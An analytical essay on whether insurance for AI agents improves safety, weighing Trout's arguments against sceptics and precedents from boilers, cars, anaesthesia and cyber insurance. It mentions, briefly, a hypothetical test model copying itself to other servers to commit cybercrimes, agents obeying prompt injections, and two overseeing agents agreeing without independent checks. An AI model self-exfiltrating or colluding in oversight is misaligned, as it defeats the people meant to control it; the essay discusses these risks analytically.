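Trout proposes answering such questions in two steps. The analyst first looks for distortions, meaning reasons why uninsured firms take too little care, such as judgment-proofness, competition, the expectation of a government bailout and overconfidence. If there are none, firms already take about the right amount of care and an insurer can't improve on it. If there are some, the analyst then asks whether insurers are able and motivated to correct them, which depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and how much insurers compete.

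He sorts accidents by size and by whether the victims are customers. His AI examples are roughly these:

| | Customers are harmed | Outsiders are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted text |
| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a major platform, which shuts down | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

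Trout expects insurance to add the least incentive for safety when accidents are small and harm customers. Customers who get bad results stop buying, so the developer has a reason to fix the product even if nobody sues. He points out that a company that stopped its product from inventing answers would have a large advantage over its competitors. In the product liability research he reviews, stricter liability sometimes improved safety and sometimes had little effect. If liability has a modest effect on the safety of these products, liability insurance probably does too.

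The argument depends on customers being able to see how safe a product is. When they can't, firms tend to take too little care, and an insurer can help by vouching for the product with its own money. Trout accepts that insurance does this for business buyers, who often cannot judge what an AI system will do once it runs throughout their company.

He expects insurance to add most to the incentive to test for rare disasters that harm outsiders, because the victims are not customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. People often treat very small chances as zero, and a manager who stays four years has only about a 4 percent chance of seeing a once-a-century accident. In the example, a founder who treated the 1 percent risk as zero would see no benefit in the test, but a $10 million premium is harder to ignore. Regulators also require insurers to plan for rare events. Under European rules,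 insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence.

Judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, plays a smaller part in this argument than it once did. In 2024 Trout gave it as the first reason to require insurance. In his 2025 article, he compared AI companies' finances with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He was surprised to find that the largest companies could pay it, though several startups probably could not.

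This change makes Trout's case harder to prove. A rational firm that can pay the whole $1 billion already gains $5 million from the test. The best-designed policy would save it the same $5 million in premiums, and any other policy would save it less. Trout acknowledges a version of this, writing that fair premiums alone would not correct the effects of a race for market share. Insurance would help rich developers only if they ignore or underrate rare risks, or if insurers do things the developers would not, such as fund safety research or enforce a minimum standard.

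Trout's evidence that developers neglect rare risks is suggestive at best. He cites reports of rushed safety evaluations and OpenAI's disbanding of a team that studied how to control future systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority but fewer answered "much more", which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. However, the survey measured researchers' opinions, not company spending.

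### Trout's claim and the products on sale

Trout wrote in 2025 that the AI insurance then on sale covered only small and medium product accidents. He is still right about the size, since the $50 million ceiling on standalone AI policies is half his threshold for a catastrophe. But "product accidents" is a less accurate description, because the defamation claims that Testudo covers, the discrimination claims in Cowbell's announced policy and accidents under Apollo's programme for Uber can all involve people who never bought the product.

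Today's insurance may have the most potential to increase testing where agents cause small harms to people who did not choose them. A retailer whose coding agent deletes a database will notice and may well change supplier, as Trout's argument predicts. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool is not the tool's customer and may never learn what happened. Even an airline passenger misinformed by a chatbot did not choose the chatbot and may have few other airlines to fly with. In these cases, companies lose few customers over the harm, so a premium that depended on tests could make a difference. Most insurers, however, still price AI risk on revenue and similar measures, which makes s close to zero in the formula above.

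Insurance may also add little testing because of who buys it. Trout notes that overconfident people tend to buy less insurance than they should, while worried people buy more, although he is unsure whether this holds for firms. If it does, the companies that choose an audited AI policy would be mostly those that already test carefully, and the insurer would be paying for, or taking credit for, tests that would have happened anyway. He says it is too early to tell how these products affect the care companies take.

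The products do almost nothing about disasters that harm outsiders, where Trout sees the most room for improvement. He thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He does not expect insurers to offer substantial cover for AI catastrophes on their own, and proposes legally requiring the leading developers to buy it.

Such cover would lead to testing only if insurers could tell which tests reduce the risk, and claims data would help little. Fifty firms like the one in the example would together cause about one disaster every two years without the test and about one every four years with it, and it would take decades to be confident that the test was responsible for the difference. Insurers would have to set discounts by modelling how a disaster might happen, so a test for a failure that nobody has imagined would earn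 no discount. Trout thinks insurers can do such modelling reasonably well for dangers they have identified, but he concedes that the September 11, 2001 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns caught them unprepared.

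## Did insurers make earlier technologies safer?

People who expect insurers to make AI agents safer usually argue from history. Insurers covered steam boilers, electrical equipment, cars and surgery when these were far more dangerous than they are now, and insurers did more than pay claims. Trout and colleagues use several such cases to show what insurers could achieve. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. Sceptics point to cyber insurance, which has a much weaker record.

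Engineers, lawmakers and more experienced users also made these technologies safer, so insurers deserve only part of the credit. The evidence on how large a part is mostly indirect.

### Steam boilers and factory machines

In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded, killing workers and wrecking factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections. Its engineers looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and a large part of the premium paid for their visits. The company, now called HSB, sells AI liability insurance.

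Inspecting boilers made financial sense for insurers because an explosion was expensive and an engineer could find many of its causes in a single visit. Boilers were also much alike, so what an engineer learned in one factory was useful in the next.

Boiler explosions eventually became rare, but insurers share the credit with lawmakers and engineers. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code about a decade later. Boilermakers used better steel, and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. Many states also made inspection compulsory and let insurers' engineers carry it out, so owners there could no longer avoid it by finding a more lenient insurer.

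The law mattered at least as much for other factory accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American law made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and that insurers' inspectors and safety engineers then worked to prevent them. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably contributed, but the decline also reflects other changes in those two decades, such as better machinery, the Depression and wartime production. Insurers would have had little reason to prevent injuries if workers had still borne the cost.

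### Electrical equipment

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was starting fires in the buildings they covered. The laboratory writes safety standards, tests products against them, and lets products that pass carry its mark. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use the mark to judge whether a risk was insurable, and legislators later wrote the mark into law.

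Insurers supplied the early money and created lasting demand for testing, but manufacturers later paid for it through fees because they needed the mark to sell their products. Similarly, the company that makes an AI agent pays for the audit behind its AIUC-1 certificate, partly to reassure buyers. Unlike Underwriters Laboratories, which does not sell insurance, AIUC earns commission on policies for companies it has certified.

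The spread of the mark shows that the laboratory was influential, but not how many fires it prevented. Still, electrical goods were well suited to this kind of testing. If a sample toaster does not overheat, other toasters with the same parts almost certainly won't either, and an inspector can visit the factory to check that the parts have not changed. AI agents are less suited to it because a software company can change its agent overnight, and even an unchanged agent may answer the same question differently the next time.

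### Cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is the clearest case of insurers paying for tests themselves. Car insurers and their trade associations set it up in 1959 and finance it jointly. It crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings, so it can influence manufacturers even if no insurer offers a discount. A manufacturer with a poor rating risks losing sales until it redesigns the car.

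Joint funding is easy in a market as large as American car insurance, where insurers collect more than $300 billion a year in premiums. A contribution of two cents per $100 of premiums would raise about $60 million there, but only $20,000 in an AI insurance market with $100 million in premiums.

Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the institute's ratings. It is hard to say how much, because by their account the ratings and government rules each led to changes in the other. Manufacturers redesigned cars to score better, regulators could then raise the legal minimum, and the institute responded by making its ratings stricter. Some of the redesign would presumably have happened under government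 rules alone, but perhaps later.

Trout and colleagues also say the institute contributed to a 90 percent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Its share of that fall cannot have been large, because the rate had already dropped from about 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to about 5 by 1960, when the institute was a year old.

Insurers also helped get airbags into cars. They lobbied for a federal requirement, and when the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have put airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, the insurer State Farm sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. Insurers had a direct financial interest because they paid many of the medical bills from crashes.

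Car insurance may have made driving more dangerous. Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers as more of them bought insurance. A policy can make its owner less careful even while insurers' joint research makes everyone's car safer. This suggests that the number of policies sold for AI agents is a poor guide to how much insurers are improving safety.

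### Anaesthesia

Malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose steeply in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s, their professional society began the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on closed malpractice claims. Anaesthetists read the files to work out what went wrong and what might have prevented it, and the society uses the results to recommend safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, premiums fell by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted these practices.

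Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to about 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard the project and other efforts by mutual insurers (insurers owned by their policyholders) as a major cause. But the project did not yet exist in the 1970s, and anaesthesia changed in other ways. In the 1980s, hospitals began to use pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, and monitors for carbon dioxide in the breath. Both can warn an anaesthetist that a patient is not breathing properly before the brain is damaged. Drugs and training also improved.

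The claims files provided some of the evidence for using the new monitors, so the monitors are only partly a rival explanation. A hospital might have bought a pulse oximeter anyway, but evidence that patients had died for lack of one, together with a lower premium, would have been a good reason to buy it sooner.

Trout and colleagues add that death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56 percent of claims in the 1970s and 32 percent in the 1990s. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share can fall without any drop in severe injuries. If severe claims stayed at 56 while other claims rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would also fall to 32 percent. Premiums are more convincing evidence, since they fell substantially even though the average payment per paid claim rose. That would be hard to explain unless claims had become much less common.

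The insurers spent fairly little on this work. They supplied files they already had and offered discounts they could recover through lower claims. Doctors did most of the analysis, and their profession had its own reasons to want the results.

### Cyber insurance: why questionnaires replaced tests

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI agent cover, because it also involves fast-changing software inside companies that insurers cannot easily inspect. The industry dates largely from 2002, when California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents about breaches of their personal information. People who learned of a theft could sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detection and investigation, and $170,000 on notifying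 people. Insurers first covered these costs and later added cover for other threats, including ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays.

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to make this market grow. The hope was that insurers would use claims to learn which security tools worked, give discounts to firms that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than any regulator could.

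Insurers relied instead on long questionnaires that asked whether a company encrypted its data, installed software updates promptly and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company could answer yes to the last question even if a few old accounts still needed only a password.

Small premiums help explain why insurers did not run proper tests. Trout gives typical cyber premiums as 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit. A $5 million policy would bring in $2,500 to $25,000 a year, and the insurer has to pay claims, reinsurers and brokers out of that. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that brokers and customers wanted light checks, and that many insurers kept the questionnaires to avoid upsetting them.

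Most insurers then set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security usually paid the same premium as before.

Insurers also learned little from their claims. Companies had no legal duty to report most attacks and feared lawsuits and bad publicity if they did. It was often unclear even from insurers' own files which safeguards a company had when it was attacked, because the lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations did not always want this on record. An insurer could therefore know the cost of thousands of claims without knowing whether multi-factor authentication would have prevented any of them.

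### The ransomware surge

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout and colleagues date the price swing to 2020 and 2021, and blame part of it on earlier price competition that had kept insurers from insisting on better security.

After the surge, insurers could ask for more. Trout and colleagues say the industry now agrees on minimum controls, including multi-factor authentication. Trout adds endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack, and reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host many of them. Requiring a control is easier than pricing it, because the insurer only has to be confident that multi-factor authentication, for example, is worth having, without knowing whether it cuts claims by 20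 or 50 percent.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a chronology more flattering to insurers, in which their nervousness in the 2010s made multi-factor authentication a standard practice. The account by Trout and colleagues fits the events better, because insurers would have had less need to insist on multi-factor authentication after the surge if most insured companies had already been using it properly. Others were pushing for it too. New York's financial regulator, for example, already required it of the firms it supervised, and large software companies were encouraging customers to turn it on.

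The change shows that insurers can spread a safeguard that experts already recommend and customers can install cheaply. Insurers did not discover the safeguard or pay for the research behind it, and the change came after heavy losses.

Insurers were also late to share data. Major insurers did not form CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined data, until 2021. American competition law has exemptions that allow insurers to pool loss data, but Trout and colleagues say insurers do not always use these exemptions. A company that has collected data on a new kind of risk would rather keep its advantage. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the government could have collected this information twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to do so.

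### How much of the risk cyber insurers carry

Trout and colleagues put global cyber insurance premiums at about $16 billion a year. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, give $16.6 billion for the United States alone. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the second may be a global total mislabeled as a US one.

Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of cyber losses across the economy. These estimates are inconsistent with their statement that total losses are in the tens of trillions of dollars. If losses were $10 trillion a year, insurers would cover only 0.16 percent of them even if they paid out every dollar of premium. The share could reach 1 percent only if losses were $1.6 trillion or less. Estimates of cyber losses vary enormously, so they probably show only that the insured share is small.

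Companies with cyber insurance recover only 28 percent of the cost of the average breach, according to the same report. Suppose a $50,000 security test would cut such a customer's expected losses by $100,000. The insurer would save only $28,000, so it would not pay for the test. The customer would save the other $72,000 and should buy the test anyway, but many customers don't, and insurers were supposed to solve that problem.

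### Did insured companies become more secure?

It is hard to tell, because simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies use multi-factor authentication and insurers accept only those 40. The insured companies would be better protected than the others, even though insurance had not changed what any of them did. Insured companies may also report more attacks, because they have to report an attack to claim for it.

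Researchers have dealt with this problem more successfully in car insurance. In a study Trout cites, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman looked at American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, which is the selection effect, but they became 30 percent safer once the monitoring started. A similar study of cyber insurance would follow the same companies before and after their insurer began scanning their networks or imposed a new condition.

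The evidence on cyber insurance mostly describes what insurers do and doesn't measure their customers' security. Trout quotes a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who found that new technology and data had changed insurers' behaviour only minimally and that the change was "largely symbolic". Schwarcz and Wolff judge insurers' efforts "largely ineffective" in reducing customers' overall exposure to cyber risk. Much of their evidence predates the widespread use of scanning and compulsory controls, so it may be out of date, but Trout offers no measurement of insured companies' security either. He points out that cyber insurance is profitable, with claims well under control as a share of premiums, but an insurer can achieve that by raising prices, lowering limits and adding exclusions, without any customer becoming more secure.

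Studies of pollution insurance have found mixed results. According to Trout, insurance against small and frequent pollution sometimes led companies to pollute more, or at best reduced pollution slightly. Insurance against severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced them. An insurer can check a tank's age and construction, and has a strong reason to when one leak can be very expensive. Trout also warns that few studies of any kind of insurance are good enough to show how much it changes the behaviour of cautious or overconfident customers.

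### Will AI insurance repeat the history of cyber?

Schwarcz and Wolff argued in an August 2025 paper and later, shorter articles that AI insurance will probably follow the same pattern. To reduce harm through its prices, an insurer has to know how often AI systems fail, how safe a particular customer's system is, and which safeguards work. They think cyber insurers struggled with each of these and AI insurers will struggle at least as much.

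AI failures are harder to count because companies have little reason to publicise them, and sometimes nobody knows that AI was involved. If a thief uses a language model to write a program that breaks into a company's network, the company and its insurer may think it was an ordinary attack. AI systems are also harder to assess than ordinary networks, and few insurers employ people who can do it. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red teaming. They expect insurers to base prices on revenue and industry instead, which would show AI companies that spending on safety does not lower their premiums. Insurers would then help customers limit their legal liability, for instance by requiring safeguards that look good in court.

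Some of Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of the companies surveyed had experienced a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of the breached companies had no access controls for their AI systems. The 97 percent figure is evidence that access controls help prevent breaches only if companies that escaped a breach were more likely to have them. If they were, the finding supports the opposing view that insurers can improve safety, because an insurer does not need much expertise to refuse companies that lack such a basic control.

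Schwarcz and Wolff make exceptions for narrower risks. Insurers could probably gather enough data on self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide, and they have sold guarantees of AI performance in narrow tasks for years. For most other AI systems, Schwarcz and Wolff want government to require incident reports, audits and tests. They praise a 2025 California law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. The law creates little liability for insurers to cover, since it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but think regulators can at least build up the missing data.

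In a January 2026 reply, Trout calls the lack of data trivially true, since every new risk lacks a history of losses, and says that insurers can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply. This answers part of the objection, but a test does not show which failures will lead to claims.

Trout also thinks crude prices do some good. If premiums rise with a company's size and the scale of its deployment, a company that does more risky business pays more, and some companies will hold back. This would work if insurers charged by use, but most charge by revenue, which works much less well. The premium would also have to be large enough to notice, and a $25,000 premium on a $5 million policy is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a product.

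Trout and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics about what happened in cyber insurance, but blame competition and poor coordination. They say insurers chose not to pool their data, and reinsurers chose to let the insurers they backed accept careless customers. If so, AI insurers could choose differently. Trout and colleagues also expect AI insurers to share data more readily. A hallucination rate reveals no personal information and, unlike a list of a company's security weaknesses, could not help an attacker. Because AI changes so quickly, an insurer's private data will lose its value within months, so the insurer gives up less by sharing it.

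The last point could also lead insurers to conclude that the data is not worth pooling. Pooled data on last year's agents would also be out of date, though an industry could collect enough claims to learn something before that happened, while a single insurer might not. In anaesthesia, cars and nuclear power, serious incidents fell as insurers carried out inspections and pooled incident data. Trout and colleagues say that such good outcomes are possible but not the default.

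Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic, predicting that insurance for specific, named AI losses will grow as cyber insurance did and that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They could easily be right, but a growing market wouldn't show that insurance makes AI safer. Cyber insurance became a large business while most insurers still based premiums on customers' revenue.

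The two camps agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Trout accepts that insurers will not do this well without government help, and he too wants transparency rules and clearer liability. The camps still disagree about whether insurers would add much once those rules existed. The history of multi-factor authentication suggests that insurers would help spread known safeguards, but it gives little reason to expect them to fund the search for new ones.

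### Conditions behind the successes

Insurers were more successful at making technologies safer when the product changed little, outsiders could count its failures, data was shared, and customers could not easily avoid the insurers' requirements.

| Case | Did the product stay the same after a test? | Could outsiders count failures? | Did insurers share what they learned? | Could customers avoid the requirements? |
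|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Yes, apart from wear | Yes | Partly, through national codes | Not where states required inspection |
| Electrical equipment | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through a joint laboratory | Not easily, once the law adopted the mark |
| Cars | Yes, within a model | Yes | Yes, through a joint institute | Manufacturers could not avoid public ratings |
| Anaesthesia | Practice changed slowly | Mostly | Yes, through the doctors' society | Yes, but they lost a discount |
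| Cyber | No | Often not | Hardly, before 2021 | Yes, before the ransomware surge |

The table leaves out two features that may matter as much as those it lists. The victims or their employers usually had a clear right to payment, so accidents led to claims that someone had to pay. In each of the first four cases, people outside the insurance industry (car buyers, doctors or state inspectors) also wanted the results.

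AI agents do badly on the first condition. Trout and colleagues see the pace of change as an advantage. They estimate that developing an AI agent, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear power plants. Insurers could therefore learn faster, but they would have to apply each lesson before the next model replaced the one they had studied. A lesson about how an agent is set up, such as limiting which accounts it can pay, should last longer than one about how a particular model behaves.

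Whether outsiders can count failures depends on the agent's job. A misdirected payment has a date, an amount and someone who wants the money back. Many other failures are hard to notice. Trout and colleagues write that an agent may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. If a research agent misreads a contract, the mistake may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, if one ever arises.

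Sharing of AI incident data is at an early stage. Trout and colleagues report that some major brokers have started to collect it, but insurers have not yet agreed on a common format. Insurers also have no common requirements for customers. A customer who does not want AIUC's tests can go to a competitor that promises no audits, and no law comparable to the boiler rules prevents this. Many customers may find no insurer willing to set conditions at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes American insurers as regulating AI "by withdrawal", because they exclude it from their policies without setting standards for it. Insurers that exclude AI losses have no reason to inspect their customers' AI systems.

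Among AI systems, self-driving cars meet the conditions best, because their crashes are visible, the police record them and the law on car accidents is well established. They are not agents in the sense used here, because they are not general language models given a set of tools. Among agents, the closest match is probably one with a narrow, fixed job that handles money, such as approving refunds up to a set amount. Its owner can keep the same model for a year, its errors show up in the accounts, and a hundred retailers might use agents similar enough for their losses to be worth comparing. A customer-service agent that only answers questions fits a little less well, because some customers never discover that an answer was wrong.

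Losses from general-purpose coding agents would be harder to trace to a cause. Developers update these agents often, each customer gives them different permissions, and a flaw that an agent writes into a program today may cause a loss long after the company has switched to another model. The insurer would then struggle to tell whether the agent, the programmer who approved the code or the attacker who exploited the flaw caused the loss, much as cyber insurers could not tell which missing safeguard had let an attacker in.

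## How much testing does AI insurance pay for, and of what kind?

Boiler and car insurers could afford inspections and crash tests because they collected large premiums year after year. Insurers that cover AI agents collect far less, and probably only a few million dollars a year reaches testing through them. This estimate relies on assumed figures for the number of AIUC-1 certificates, the price of an audit, and the premiums for policies that explicitly cover AI, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

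### A rough estimate

Audit fees are the most likely source of money for testing. In a 2025 profile of AIUC, Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, compared AIUC-1 certification to a SOC 2 security audit, which it priced at $20,000 to $60,000. Only part of an AIUC-1 fee would pay for tests, because auditors also read policies, settings and logs. In the low case, suppose a company pays $20,000 a year and a quarter of that, $5,000, goes to testing. In the high case, suppose it pays $60,000 for the document review plus $20,000 for each of the four quarterly rounds of tests, or $80,000 a year for testing.

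The newsletter named Cognition, ElevenLabs and Intercom among AIUC's early customers. I assume there are now 20 certificates in the low case and 200 in the high case, though 200 seems high for a company that launched in 2025. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes four to ten weeks. At eight weeks each, 200 certificates a year would mean about 30 companies in the process at any time, and AIUC would also have to run 800 quarterly rounds of tests a year.

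Some insurers also pay for tests out of premiums. This estimate assumes that all insurers together collect $20 million to $200 million a year for affirmative AI cover. The newsletter repeats a forecast of $4.7 billion a year by 2032. If premiums doubled every year until then, they would be about $73 million in 2026, which is within that range. (Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Goldman to expect a $500 billion market by 2030, about thirty times the size of today's global cyber insurance market.) The share of premiums spent on tests must vary a great deal, since Testudo sells cover without audits and Armilla evaluates models. The estimate uses shares of 1 percent and 5 percent.

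Investors may also be paying for some of the testing. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, cites an interview with Kvist and reports that AIUC has raised $40 million, though it is unclear whether this includes the $15 million it announced in 2025. AIUC could use the money to charge customers less for tests than they cost to run, as startups often do to win customers. If it spent a quarter of the $40 million on this over two years, that would be $5 million a year. Insurers might also give money to safety researchers. The low case assumes that none do, and the high case assumes they give $2 million a year in total.

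| Source of money | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' fees for tests in AIUC-1 audits | 20 × $5,000 = $0.1 million | 200 × $80,000 = $16 million |
| Insurers' own tests, paid from premiums | 1% of $20 million = $0.2 million | 5% of $200 million = $10 million |
| Investors' money spent on tests | $0 | $5 million |
| Insurers' research grants | $0 | $2 million |
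| Total | $0.3 million | $33 million |

The high total requires every generous assumption to hold. About $3 million seems a reasonable guess, since it is ten times the low estimate and about a tenth of the high one. Even that may overstate how much testing insurance pays for, because the first row includes certified companies that never buy a policy.

For comparison, the British government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million) in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute. Spread over three years, that is about $40 million a year, more than the high estimate for insurance. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety work, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in February 2025. Developers' own spending is harder to compare because much of their safety work is also product development.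 But in October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced more than $10 million for a joint fund for outside safety researchers, three times the middle guess for insurance.

Insurers' spending on tests could grow quickly. If premiums reached the forecast $4.7 billion in 2032 and insurers still spent 1 to 5 percent of them on tests, they would spend $47 million to $235 million that year. That could rival a public institute's budget, though it would pay for quite different work.

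### Audits that companies would have bought anyway

Companies that sell software to large businesses already pay for audits because their customers demand them. According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, 72 percent of vendors had undergone a compliance audit specifically to win a client, and 29 percent had lost a deal because they lacked a certificate. The newsletter puts the market for SOC 2 services at $4.2 billion in 2024. Companies buy these audits without an insurance policy, which is good evidence that an audit market can grow large without insurers.

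Demand for AI audits seems to work similarly. Zeltser, who has no stake in AIUC, thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 certification would be that buyers ask for it. According to the newsletter, a startup that sells a customer-support agent to the largest companies already faces custom tests, outside red teams, and legal and security reviews. AIUC offers to replace many of these checks with one certificate and one insurance policy.

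This could even reduce the total spent on testing. Suppose ten clients each require a $20,000 red-team exercise, costing the startup or its clients $200,000 in total. One AIUC-1 certificate at the high price of $140,000 would save them $60,000, if the clients accept it. The agent might still be better tested, if one thorough examination finds more than ten hurried ones that all try the same attacks, but AIUC would have reorganised the spending without adding to it.

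Some evidence suggests that the certificate leads to extra tests. The support company Ada described its AIUC-1 testing as "far exceeding typical enterprise requirements". AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks before insurers offered it a policy. Both statements come from companies that sell or advertise the certificate, and neither gives the number of tests Ada or ElevenLabs would have run without it.

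*Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reported mixed reactions to the certificate among founders in the week AIUC launched. The sceptical founders are the ones whose behaviour an insurer could change, because they would not have bought the audit for its own sake. A founder who was doubtful in 2025 may since have had a client insist on the certificate.

Insurance probably adds more to repeat testing than to the first test. A client who sees a valid certificate when signing a contract may never ask about it again. An insurer pays for failures throughout the year, so it has a reason to require continued testing in the policy. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues note that a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can already lead to disputes over whether a cyber insurer must pay. The risk of losing cover gives a company a reason to keep testing.

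Insurance can also increase testing by bringing more agents into use. In its release, AIUC attributes most failed AI pilots to legal and security concerns. If a policy reassures a client's lawyers, an agent that would have stayed in a pilot goes live, and somebody tests it every quarter. The newly deployed agent also adds risk, so safety improves only if the testing prevents more harm than the agent's remaining failures cause.

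No one has compared similar companies with and without AI insurance, so the share of testing that insurance adds is a guess. If between a tenth and a half of the $3 million pays for tests that would not otherwise have happened, insurance adds $300,000 to $1.5 million of testing a year. Ten insured startups, each with a large new client, could account for all of that added testing.

### Who benefits from a test

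Most of this testing helps the company that buys it, which can then fix an agent that invents refund rules, leaks one customer's data to another, or obeys prompt injections. The company's insurer benefits too, and the two can share the cost.

A company can also have reason to pay for a test that benefits many others. ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform. Tests of the platform benefit those customers, and ElevenLabs can recover the cost through the price of its service. Foundation model providers can likewise recover the cost of testing a model for invented answers, since their customers will pay more for a reliable model.

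Funding fails when the benefits of the work spread to people whom nobody can charge. Much of the work that people concerned about AI safety most want, such as research into why models develop goals their makers did not intend, has this problem.

When AI agents belong to different companies, it is hard to see which company should pay to test them together. In an experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. A test of either agent alone would have missed this. If the agents had belonged to two companies, whichever company paid for a joint test would have been paying partly to protect the other, and neither could have repaired the other's agent.

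Trout and colleagues expect that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time. If each costs $300,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, the whole field would cost at most $15 million a year.

### Why competing insurers underfund shared work

Suppose ten insurers each cover a tenth of the market, and a $3 million research project would reduce the industry's claims by $10 million. The project is worthwhile for the industry, but an insurer that paid for it alone would save only $1 million on its own claims and lose $2 million overall. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $300,000 and save $1 million. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, because it would save the same $1 million without paying anything. If every insurer reasons this way, nobody funds the project, which is known as the free-rider problem.

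An insurer will pay for the whole project itself only if

m × B > C,

where m is its share of the industry's claims, B is the total reduction in claims and C is the cost. Here m has to be above 30 percent. Few insurers have that much of a market, but a reinsurer that backs many insurers might. With 40 percent of the claims, it would save $4 million and come out $1 million ahead. This is one reason to look to reinsurers for money, and Trout and colleagues do regard them, along with the firms that model catastrophes, as well placed to shape the research.

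Exclusions make the problem worse because they remove losses from B. Suppose the research would prevent $10 million of losses, but exclusions leave companies to bear $8 million of them. Insurers would then save only $2 million in total, which is less than the research costs, so funding it would not be worthwhile for them even if they all shared the cost. Excluding failures of foundation models, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, also leaves insurers with little reason to study what goes wrong inside the models.

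Research on misaligned goals does badly on both counts. Its results are mostly public, so every insurer could use them, and most of the harm it might prevent lies outside current policies. It may also take a decade to prevent any harm, while policies last a year. The closest proposal in Trout and colleagues' agenda is probably to track tendencies such as flattery, cooperation and betrayal across the agents in use, once the science is good enough, in case they predict losses. An insurer could conceivably use such data to set prices, but it would depend on others to discover how to measure the tendencies.

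### The proposed incident database

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database of AI incidents that combines insurers' claims with public reports. Each entry would record the type of system, the underlying model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and any known cause. It would also include technical evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions, where available.

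By pooling their claims data, insurers could notice a real change in the failure rate much sooner than any one of them could alone. If ten insurers with 20 claims a year each combined their data, chance would move the yearly count by about 7 percent, compared with 22 percent for a single insurer.

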